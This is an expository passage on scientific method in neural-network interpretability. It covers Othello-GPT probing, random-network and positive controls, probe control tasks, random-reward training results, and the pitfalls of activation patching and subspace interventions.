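Even a failed prediction does not by itself show that the idea is wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis alone. It also tests assumptions about the instruments and the rest of the theory, so a failure shows only that at least one of these is false. In 1951 the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine extended the argument to knowledge in general, and philosophers now call this the Duhem-Quine problem. In machine learning, a prediction can also fail because of a problem with the code, the dataset, the labels or the choice of layer.

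Suppose a researcher is 70% sure of her idea and 80% sure that her experiment works properly, and that her prediction will succeed if both are right and fail otherwise. If the two are independent and the prediction fails, her belief in the idea should fall to 32% and her belief in the experiment to 55%, because either or both could be wrong.

Now suppose she had first tried the experiment on a case where she knew the effect was present, and this had made her 98% sure that the experiment worked. The same failure would cut her belief in the idea to about 4%. Checking the experiment in advance therefore makes a failure far more informative. A researcher who likes her idea can always find something else to blame for a failure, and checking first removes that temptation. A repair to the experiment is more believable if it leads to a new prediction that could also fail.

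### The Othello case

In one well-documented case, a failure of this kind misled careful researchers about how a network encoded information internally. The case involved Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 grid. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they flip the trapped discs to their own colour.

For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, not the board, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

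A model trained on Othello games might choose legal moves only because it had memorised games. To test this, the team trained another copy on data that left out every game beginning with one particular opening move, out of four possible. That copy still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, although it had seen none of the test games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. Small non-linear probes, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, had error rates as low as 1.7%. The team also altered the activations until the non-linear probe read a different board, and the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the new board. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

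Much of Nanda's work assumes that networks represent features as directions in the space of activations, which a linear probe can find. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda recalls that the edits convinced him Li's team had found something real, but that the failure of the linear probes "felt off". The network might have used a non-linear code, or it might have stored some simpler features linearly, and the non-linear probe computed the board state from them. By Nanda's account, Olah had recorded a prediction in advance that the probe was computing the board state this way, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected a non-linear code.

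Nanda spent about 20 hours on the puzzle, much of it without a hypothesis. He changed the last move of one game so that a square he called C0 went from legal to illegal, then copied activations between the two versions. One of about 16,000 neurons recovered 75% of the difference on its own. He looked at the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, where that neuron was most active. Some had a black disc on D1 and a white one on E2, and others had the reverse.

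The pattern became consistent when he swapped the colours on every other move. E2 always held a disc belonging to the player about to move, and D1 always held one of the opponent's. "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based", he wrote in his notes. The network predicts moves for both sides, so it can use the same rules for both if it labels discs "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

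Suppose the network stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs":

| Disc on the square | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | −1 |
| White | −1 | +1 |

A black disc gives +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so a probe can't determine colour from this number alone. It has to multiply the number by a value representing whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do this because it only adds up weighted activations, but a non-linear one can do the equivalent. Nanda suspects this is how Li's successful probes worked.

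If his idea was right, a linear probe trained only on positions with Black to move should succeed, because "mine" always means black in those positions. This did not follow from the non-linear explanation. The probe achieved near-perfect accuracy, and it transferred fairly well to White's turns when he swapped the labels.

The full paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), tested the idea more strictly. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, while linear probes for black, white and empty reached 75%. The team then used the probe's directions to edit the network's record of a square, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Across 1,000 cases, the network made an average of 0.10 errors with the edit and 2.72 without it. The probes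 had found a linear code, and the edits showed that the network uses it to choose moves. Wattenberg, an author of both papers, had expected the opposite.

The original measurements were sound, and the failed linear probes were evidence against a linear code for black and white, but no one had yet considered the correct explanation. In Duhem's terms, the faulty assumption was the choice of labels. Nanda and colleagues cite the case as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

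Nanda's edits illustrate the risk of blaming the experiment too readily. The first edit that failed was to layer 4, so he tried layer 3 instead, and that worked. His explanation was that the network spreads the computation over neighbouring layers. He may be right, but trying another layer also gave him another chance to succeed. He called the edits the weakest part of his investigation, and the 1,000 test cases in the later paper are much better evidence.

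The neuron that prompted this investigation is still only partly explained. Nanda guessed that it detects a diagonal line in which C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, which makes C0 a legal move. Nearly all its strongest activations came from positions with that line. But when he searched for positions with the line, he found many where the neuron's activation was negative. If he had looked only at the strongest activations, as researchers often do with neurons, he would have found nothing wrong with his guess.

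Later work mostly supports the explanation that the network represents the board linearly. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared the probes with a simple predictor that labels each disc by who placed it and ignores flips. The predictor got 80% of squares right and the linear black-and-white probe only 74%, so that probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. With the "mine" and "theirs" labels, a linear probe got 99%, against 81% for the simple predictor. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that linear probes with these labels also work on networks trained on variants of the game. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

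But the network's internal board does not explain everything it does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about halfway through a game, the network often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes the board. Editing the internal board still changed its moves this late in the game, so they suggested that the network may use several methods at once.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, adapted Othello models to new tasks using small datasets whose answers depended on the board. The models tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next rather than the board itself. This result is compatible with the linear code, because a network can use information for one task without relying on it when learning another. But it counts against the broader claim that such a model understands the game through its representation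 of the board.

### Doubting too early

Too much caution could have ended Nanda's investigation on its first weekend. When he thought of the "mine" and "theirs" labels, his evidence was little more than one neuron and 30 positions. His instinct was to study many more neurons before going further, but he decided to train the probe immediately because the idea would matter a great deal if it was true, and because he was late for work.

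He had never trained a probe before. He guessed the settings, chose a layer without comparing it with others and skipped the usual precautions for squares that are nearly always empty. A reviewer could fairly have objected to any of these shortcuts in a finished paper, but they were more likely to hide a linear code than to produce near-perfect accuracy when there was no such code. A rough test is often good enough when its flaws would mostly make the idea look wrong rather than right.

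Even so, Nanda warns that beginners have less sense of which steps they can safely skip, and he thinks he was lucky that the project turned out so well. One success doesn't show that such boldness usually works, especially since researchers seldom write up hunches that fail. Here a wrong guess would have wasted a few hours, and the stricter tests came before the paper. His co-author, Andrew Lee, ran all of the paper's experiments.

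## What should a striking result be compared with?

An accuracy, a correlation or a benchmark gain means little until a researcher knows what she would have seen if the interesting explanation were false. For example, the linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT look much less successful when compared with probes on an untrained network, or with a predictor that ignores every flip in the game.

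### Four comparisons

Researchers mostly use four comparisons, and each catches a different mistake. For the probe that picked out nouns with 85% accuracy, they would be:

| Comparison | What the researcher does | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Works out the best score possible without looking at the activations | Treating a guessable answer as a discovery |
| Simpler method | Labels each word with its usual part of speech, from a list | Crediting something sophisticated with an easy result |
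| Null model | Trains the same probe on a network with random weights | Crediting the network's training with something already in the input |
| Positive control | Tests the method on something known to be present | Concluding that something is absent when the method could not have found it |

Even the score from guessing depends on how common each class is. If half the test words are nouns, guessing gives 50% accuracy. If only a fifth are, a probe that never answers "noun" is right 80% of the time, so 85% accuracy is much less impressive.

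The simpler method has to be a strong one. If the word list scored 84%, the probe's extra point would be weak evidence that the model infers parts of speech from context. If a researcher spends a week tuning her own method and ten minutes tuning the simpler one, the comparison partly measures the difference in tuning effort.

Null models and positive controls take more explaining, and interpretability researchers neglected both for years.

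### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to track the task. A scan measures so many places that a few will seem to respond by chance, and the analysis did not correct for the number of tests.

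The salmon was a null model. It was dead and could not respond to the photographs, so any signal had to come from the scanner or the statistics. In a living volunteer, the same false signals could have been mistaken for a finding about emotion.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. They averaged each layer's activations over each sentence and looked for correlations between the label and the averages' main directions of variation. Some correlations were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted the labels better than chance.

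The correlations are easy to dismiss because the team deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, as in the salmon study, and did not expect such weak correlations to survive one. The probe is more troubling, because it predicted the labels of sentences it had not been trained on. It probably worked because a random network still responds to each word in a distinct and consistent way, which preserves the information about sentiment already in the words. A review containing "dreadful" produces different activations from one containing "delightful", and a probe can learn the difference.

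### Testing against random networks

The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to replace chance with random networks as the standard to beat. A researcher chooses a score, such as the accuracy of a probe, and measures it on the trained network. She then makes B copies of the network with random weights, repeats the whole analysis on each, and calculates:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

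If the noun probe gets 85% on the trained model, and 3 of 100 random copies reach 85% or more, then p = 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding one to the top and bottom of the fraction counts the trained network alongside the random copies. This prevents p from being zero and keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen threshold, however few copies she makes. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the conventional 5% threshold.

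The team tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On the sentiment task, which used 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random networks. Beating chance was therefore no evidence that BERT had learned anything about sentiment. The result is only weak evidence that BERT had learned nothing about it, because the later layers showed a growing advantage over the random networks.

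The second task was labelling parts of speech, a fuller version of the noun question. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and their lead was much smaller than their lead over simple guessing. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network, and random layers preserve it.

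The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small open model called Pythia-160m. The team kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers, while the trained network's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. The results therefore support a weaker version of the claim that the model represents geography. Training put much of the information into the embeddings, and the later layers improved on it only modestly.

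The error in these tasks comes when a researcher moves from "sentiment can be read from these activations" to "the network has learned to represent sentiment". To support the second claim, she needs to know how much better a probe reads sentiment from the trained network than from a random one. Correcting for multiple tests would not have helped with any of these tasks, because the effects were large compared with chance. More data would not have helped either, because if a probe can read sentiment from a random network, testing it on more reviews will only make that more certain.

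She also has to choose what to randomize. Randomizing every weight tests whether training matters. Randomizing all the weights except the embeddings, as in the geography test, isolates what the later layers contribute. Shuffling the labels checks whether the method would find a pattern in anything. A partly trained network can show when the effect appeared. Several of these tests take little compute even for large models because they need no retraining. None of them is necessary in the first week of a project, since the paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to find hypotheses worth testing.

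Comparing a trained network with random ones also can't show which explanation is correct when several fit the trained network equally well. This problem is called non-identifiability, and the paper describes it as more fundamental.

### Earlier warnings about pictures and probes

Researchers had warned about explanations of random networks well before this. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) examined methods that highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most to a network's decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised the weights of a trained object-recognition network in stages, starting with those nearest the output. A map that explains the network's decision should change as the network loses what it learned.

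Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. The team also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their maps with those from properly trained networks. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests. An edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained model, produced pictures very similar to some of the maps.

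Visual inspection was not enough to judge another method, Integrated Gradients. In its map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the team had randomised many of the network's layers. But the map's values were very different, because the randomisation had scrambled which pixels counted for the decision and which counted against it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of this comparison depends on the task and the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when the researchers used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. If a photograph contains only a bird, a good explanation and an outline will both highlight the bird, so similar maps are weaker evidence against a method than they first appear.

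The choice of comparison can also decide which method scores best. These maps are often scored by replacing the pixels they rank highest and measuring how quickly the network's confidence falls. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) varied the replacement, using options such as black, blur or noise, and the ranking of more than 15 methods changed. They proved that this happens even for a linear model, where replacing pixels with zeros favours one group of methods and adding random noise favours another.

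For probes, the best-known warning concerns the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a powerful enough probe can learn almost any labelling, whether or not the network has done any useful work. To measure this, they invented control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 that the real task used for parts of speech. "Cat" might always be number 17, for example. A probe can only learn such labels by memorising them word by word. They then defined:

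selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are practically tied on the real task, but the large non-linear probe does almost as well on the nonsense task, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Low selectivity does not show that the information is missing, since the linear probe recovered it from the same activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, treats a low value as a sign that researchers cannot tell what the probe has used.

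Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about which layer better represents parts of speech. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to identify and memorise.

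Researchers can check a probe's result against a control task, which keeps the trained network but assigns each word a random label, or against a randomly initialised network, which keeps the real labels. A probe can pass one test and fail the other, so researchers sometimes need both.

The random labels drew objections too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in the real task, while it has only one label in the control. This makes the control unusually easy to memorise and unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a new kind of probe that got 74% on the control task, making it the least selective of those tested, although a different check had ranked it the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe could explain success on random labels.

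Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, so they were detecting more than position.

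### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders seemed less exposed to this problem because researchers could read the results. If an item in the dictionary responds to legal terms, researchers might conclude that the network has a concept of law. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks with no concepts would produce equally readable items.

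They trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size they used the trained model, the model before training, and two versions with the trained weights replaced by random numbers of a similar scale, one of which kept the trained embeddings. In a fifth version, they replaced each occurrence of a word in the trained model's input with fresh random noise, so that even the words were unrecognisable.

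The team sampled 100 dictionary items from each SAE. A language model read the texts that activated an item most strongly and wrote a description of what they had in common. It then used that description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the item. A high score means that the description predicts when the item activates.

On the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped. Only the version fed with noise scored nearly at chance. The SAEs often reconstructed the activations with similar accuracy, too.

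The examples help explain why. In one untrained network, an item responded to "trainers" in text about both tennis coaches and running shoes. In a randomised network, an item responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Items like these are easy to describe because each responds to a single token, but the response doesn't depend on what the token means. A random network preserves information about which words it was given, and an SAE can recover that information.

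Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the trained networks from the random ones: how widely each item's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, and some items responded to many different words that shared a meaning. In random networks, items mostly responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer. They conclude only that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found something the network learned, and SAEs may still find such things.

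Other evidence supports keeping the conclusion narrow. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that similar scores did separate trained from random one-layer networks, and Heap's team also saw a clearer gap in its smallest models. SAEs also extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess than from random ones. An SAE may correctly describe some computation that a random network performs, but that would not justify a researcher in presenting the SAE's output as knowledge the model acquired in training.

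*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. The partly random SAEs scored close to normal ones on three standard tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions predicted the items, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single item, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact without disturbing others.

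Some of the restricted SAEs were less random than those figures suggest. One version could adjust its random directions as long as each kept a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, which allows up to 36% of a direction's squared length to be new (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). That version matched normal SAEs at editing, but the editing score dropped to about 0.6 when the directions were completely frozen. The result for detecting concepts is harder to attribute to these adjustments, since fully frozen SAEs equalled normal ones at one setting. In a dictionary of more than 70,000 items, some will line up with almost any concept by luck. The team describes its work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

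### Checking that a method can find anything

A null model shows whether a method finds things that are not there, but checking that it finds what is there requires a positive control. Korznikov's team ran one by constructing artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic of two versions, four types of SAE accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as good performance. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, and the best recovered 43%. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those in a real network, but nobody could have discovered this failure on a real network, because its true features are unknown.

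The scores that researchers give to explanations need the same check. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a neuron that responds to pets and is shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A common procedure is to collect the pictures that activate the neuron and ask people whether the description fits them. "Animal" fits the two dogs and the cat, so it scores as well as "pet". If researchers instead start from pictures that fit the description and check whether the neuron responds, "dog" gets a perfect score. Dividing the number of pictures that meet both conditions by the number that meet either gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". Of the 18 scoring methods that Oikarinen's team tested, five detected when a correct description became much too narrow or too broad.

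Positive controls matter most when a researcher wants to report that she found nothing. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes six measurements that gave plausible but misleading numbers in one research programme. One came from a study of whether the language model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct uses moral content to determine whether to refuse a request.

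1. Find the direction in the model's activations that separates refusing from complying, and three directions that together capture moral content.
2. Measure how much of the refusal direction lies within the space those three directions span, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. A low value would suggest that refusal has little to do with morality.
3. Repeat the measurement with random directions that vary in the same way as the model's activations. Only 5% of them scored above 0.557, which set the level a real effect would have to beat.
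4. As a positive control, leave out a moral direction, rebuild the space from the others and measure the one left out. It ought to score well, since it is moral content by construction.

The moral directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47. They did not stand out from random directions even in a test of whether they were moral. A low score for refusal at that point in the text would therefore have been uninformative, but without step 4 it would have looked like a clear negative result.

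The cause was the measurement's location, a marker just before the model starts its reply. The activations there consist of thousands of numbers but vary in only about 15 independent ways. A random direction in n dimensions typically has about √(3/n) of its length inside a given three-dimensional subspace. With 4,000 dimensions that is 0.03, so a score of 0.45 would be remarkable. With the 14.7 dimensions Reblitz-Richardson estimated, it is 0.45, the same as the moral directions scored. Within the text of the request itself, the activations varied in 40 or more ways, so chance scores would be lower there and a real effect easier to distinguish.

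Researchers still need the control after counting the dimensions that the activations occupy, because a low count doesn't always make the measurement unusable. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the activations at the equivalent point occupied about as few dimensions, but the moral directions scored 0.53 against a random level of 0.48, so the measurement was usable.

A second failure from the same programme could be found with arithmetic alone. The contributions of a model's parts should have added up to 1, but they added up to 3.05. The automatic check had passed the result because it only required a total of at least 0.9. The calculation had skipped a step in which the model rescales its activations, and including that step brought the total to 0.9999.

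Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that this evidence is limited. It comes from one research programme, each failure appeared in only one or two of four models, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. But the argument for positive controls holds however common such failures are, because a method that misses something known to be present cannot show that something else is absent.

### Rewarding a model at random

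The same reasoning applies to research that doesn't examine a network's internals. Many developers train language models to do better at mathematics by having them attempt problems, automatically checking the final answers, and rewarding the correct ones, which makes similar answers more likely. If scores go up, the obvious conclusion is that the model learned from the rewards.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a model with random rewards instead of correct ones. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, this raised the score of Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so almost three quarters of that improvement did not depend on the model finding out which answers were right. A 20-point gain from a new kind of reward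 in the same setup would be exciting, but it would not be evidence that the reward was better than a random one.

Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on problems from AIME 2025, a more recent competition. This made some researchers suspect that Qwen had seen MATH-500 during its original training. When they showed it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B.

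*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this suspicion with newly generated calculation problems that Qwen could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. This fits the contamination explanation well. However, long calculations also differ from competition problems in other ways, and Qwen may have had less existing skill at them for random rewards to bring out. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends the contamination explanation by proposing that misleading rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

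Shao's team argued for a different explanation, that the training algorithm's limit on the size of each update strengthens behaviours the model already has. Qwen often reasons in the style of computer code, which happens to help with mathematics. Other researchers calculated that the limit's effect is too small to explain the result. They also found that random rewards improved some models outside the Qwen family, and attributed those gains to the strength of the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and settings.

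The starting score may also be misleading. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format, which can substantially change their score before any training. If an awkward prompt lowers the starting score, training that only adapts the model to the format will look like an improvement in mathematics. A fair comparison therefore needs a good prompt for the untrained model too.

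By October 2026, researchers were using random rewards, previously a nuisance, to investigate what a model can already do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) does this on the theory that random rewards can reinforce useful behaviour only if the model can produce it from the information in the prompt. In one experiment, the researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 on meaningless strings of tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, even though there was no problem to solve.

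## When does changing a network's internals show how it works?

Suppose the noun probe beats guessing, a strong simpler method and a hundred random networks. The researcher then knows that training left information about parts of speech in the model's activations, but not whether any later layer uses it.

Language models often carry information they do not use, because most of them add each layer's output to a running total called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite a model in which a linear probe could detect how a moral question was framed, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

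Little overlap between two directions in a network doesn't rule out influence between them either. Reblitz-Richardson points out that moral content could still affect a model's decision to refuse a request even if the directions for moral content and refusal hardly overlap, because attention heads could carry information from one to the other. Researchers test whether a network uses some part of its internals by changing that part and seeing what happens to the output.

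### A patching experiment in numbers

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with the same landmarks as the earlier example. The model should complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The numbers below are invented.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is the natural logarithm of the odds of "Paris" over "Rome", so a difference of zero means the model gives both tokens the same probability.

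| Run | Sentence | Activation replaced | Paris minus Rome | Odds of Paris over Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Eiffel Tower | None | +4 | 55 to 1 |
| Altered | Colosseum | None | −4 | 1 to 55 |
| Patched | Colosseum | Layer 10, end of the landmark's name | +2 | 7 to 1 |

The two sentences are 8 points apart, and the patch moved the answer by 6:

share restored = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 75%

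The researcher repeats this for other layers and words. Suppose a patch at the last word, "in", restores only 5% in layer 10 but 95% in layer 30, where a patch at the landmark's name no longer has any effect. She can conclude that information about the city moves from the name to the last word somewhere between those layers.

She can't conclude that the layer 10 activation stores "Paris", because the patch copied everything that differs between the two landmarks, including their countries and whether they are towers. A third sentence, about the Louvre, would separate some of these possibilities, because the Louvre is in Paris but not a tower. What the experiment tests therefore depends on which second sentence she chooses.

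The measured effect of a patch also depends on the model's output before patching. Reblitz-Richardson found that when the output was already at its ceiling, the effects varied erratically between positive and negative, which made the method look broken. Patching too late causes a different error. If the model has already computed its answer by layer 20, patching the landmark's name at layer 30 will have no effect, however much the model relied on the name earlier.

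### Compensation and abnormal activations

The patch in the example tested whether changing one activation was enough to change the answer. Ablation tests whether the network needs a component, and it can underestimate the component's importance if other components compensate for its removal.

Suppose one attention head supplies 3 of the 4 points in favour of Paris. When the researcher removes it, a later head that normally does nothing supplies 2.5 points. The total falls only from 4 to 3.5, so she credits the first head with an eighth of the effect instead of three quarters. Researchers call this the hydra effect. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, has such backup heads for the earlier "Mary and John" task, where the model must end a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. The researcher can measure the first head's direct contribution by holding later heads at their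 original values, but she is then studying a combination of activations that the network would not produce by itself.

Ablation can also give activations values they don't normally take. Suppose a network stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", as in the simplified account of Othello-GPT. Setting the number to zero, or to its average over many positions, gives the later layers a value they may never have received in training. If the network then fails, the cause may be the unfamiliar value rather than the lost information.

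*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends replacing a component's activation with the one it produced on another, randomly chosen input. The replacement is a value the network does produce, but it is unrelated to the current input. This tests whether the component carries information that matters for the task, which is usually what researchers mean when they call it important. Zeroing the component instead tests whether the network would work equally well without it. Even random replacement can create unnatural combinations of activations, because two that normally vary together may now come from different inputs.

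### Switching on a dormant pathway

A layer carries many kinds of information, so researchers often want to patch only one direction within it. They can find one with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it changes the output as intended. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can produce the intended change through a pathway that is normally inactive.

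Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. For an input x, it computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so the output equals the third.

Now run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally:

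1. The hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) in the first run and (5, 0, 5) in the second.
2. The first two numbers add up to 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, a difference of 4.
3. The patch makes up this difference by adding 2 to each of them, which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is what the network would give for an input of 5, even though the patch didn't change the number that normally carries the input. The patch used information from a number that has no effect to activate one that is normally idle.

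Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the "Mary and John" task. Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two names came first, and that later heads use this signal to choose the right name. Layer 8 also contains an MLP, a block of neurons that works on each token separately, and this block had seemed to contribute little. The team used DAS to find one direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, with anything over 100% meaning that the model now preferred the wrong one on average:

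| What the patch replaced | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction cannot affect the output, because the block's output weight matrix maps it to zero. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that block are disconnected in this way. When the team removed the disconnected part, the MLP patch lost most of its effect. Replacing the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual stream has no strictly disconnected part, so there the team removed the part that does not affect the three most relevant later heads.

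The team tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so DAS had not simply memorised its training examples. They also found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned. They expect to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components exchanging a signal.

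Another interpretation is that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel out, and the patch disturbed only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly, and because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to take part in the task.

### The reply

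In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include some of the inventors of DAS, objected to the word "illusion" because the patches do change the output. They also argued that the test for illusions rejects good explanations as well.

Their example is the third number in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the input to the output. They removed the disconnected part of that direction, patched along what was left, and found only 20% of the original effect. The standard applied to GPT-2's MLP would therefore class this direction as an illusion, even though it is the correct one.

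The 20% figure depends on scaling. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and a patch along a shorter direction moves the activations less. If the remaining direction is stretched back to full length, as in the original experiments, the patch has 100% of the effect. But a patch along the misleading direction does too, because this tiny network's output depends on only one combination of hidden numbers. Without stretching, the misleading direction keeps 40% of the effect, more than the correct one. The test therefore can't identify the right direction in the copying network with or without stretching, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

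They also argued that the MLP direction had hardly any effect to explain. Patching it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model normally gets about 92% right. The 46.7% measures a change in log odds, which can be large even when the probabilities barely change. If a model's confidence in a name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, its log odds halve but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so three that each shift the log odds by half would together change the answer. This defence is reasonable for GPT-2, which on average gave the right name odds of about 33 to 1, because halving the log odds reduces that to about 6 to 1.

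Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is harder to answer. Makelov's team trained directions to change facts the network recalls, such as the Eiffel Tower's city, but they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues would expect to find a direction that passes this test almost anywhere in the network, and would doubt that it works on other facts.

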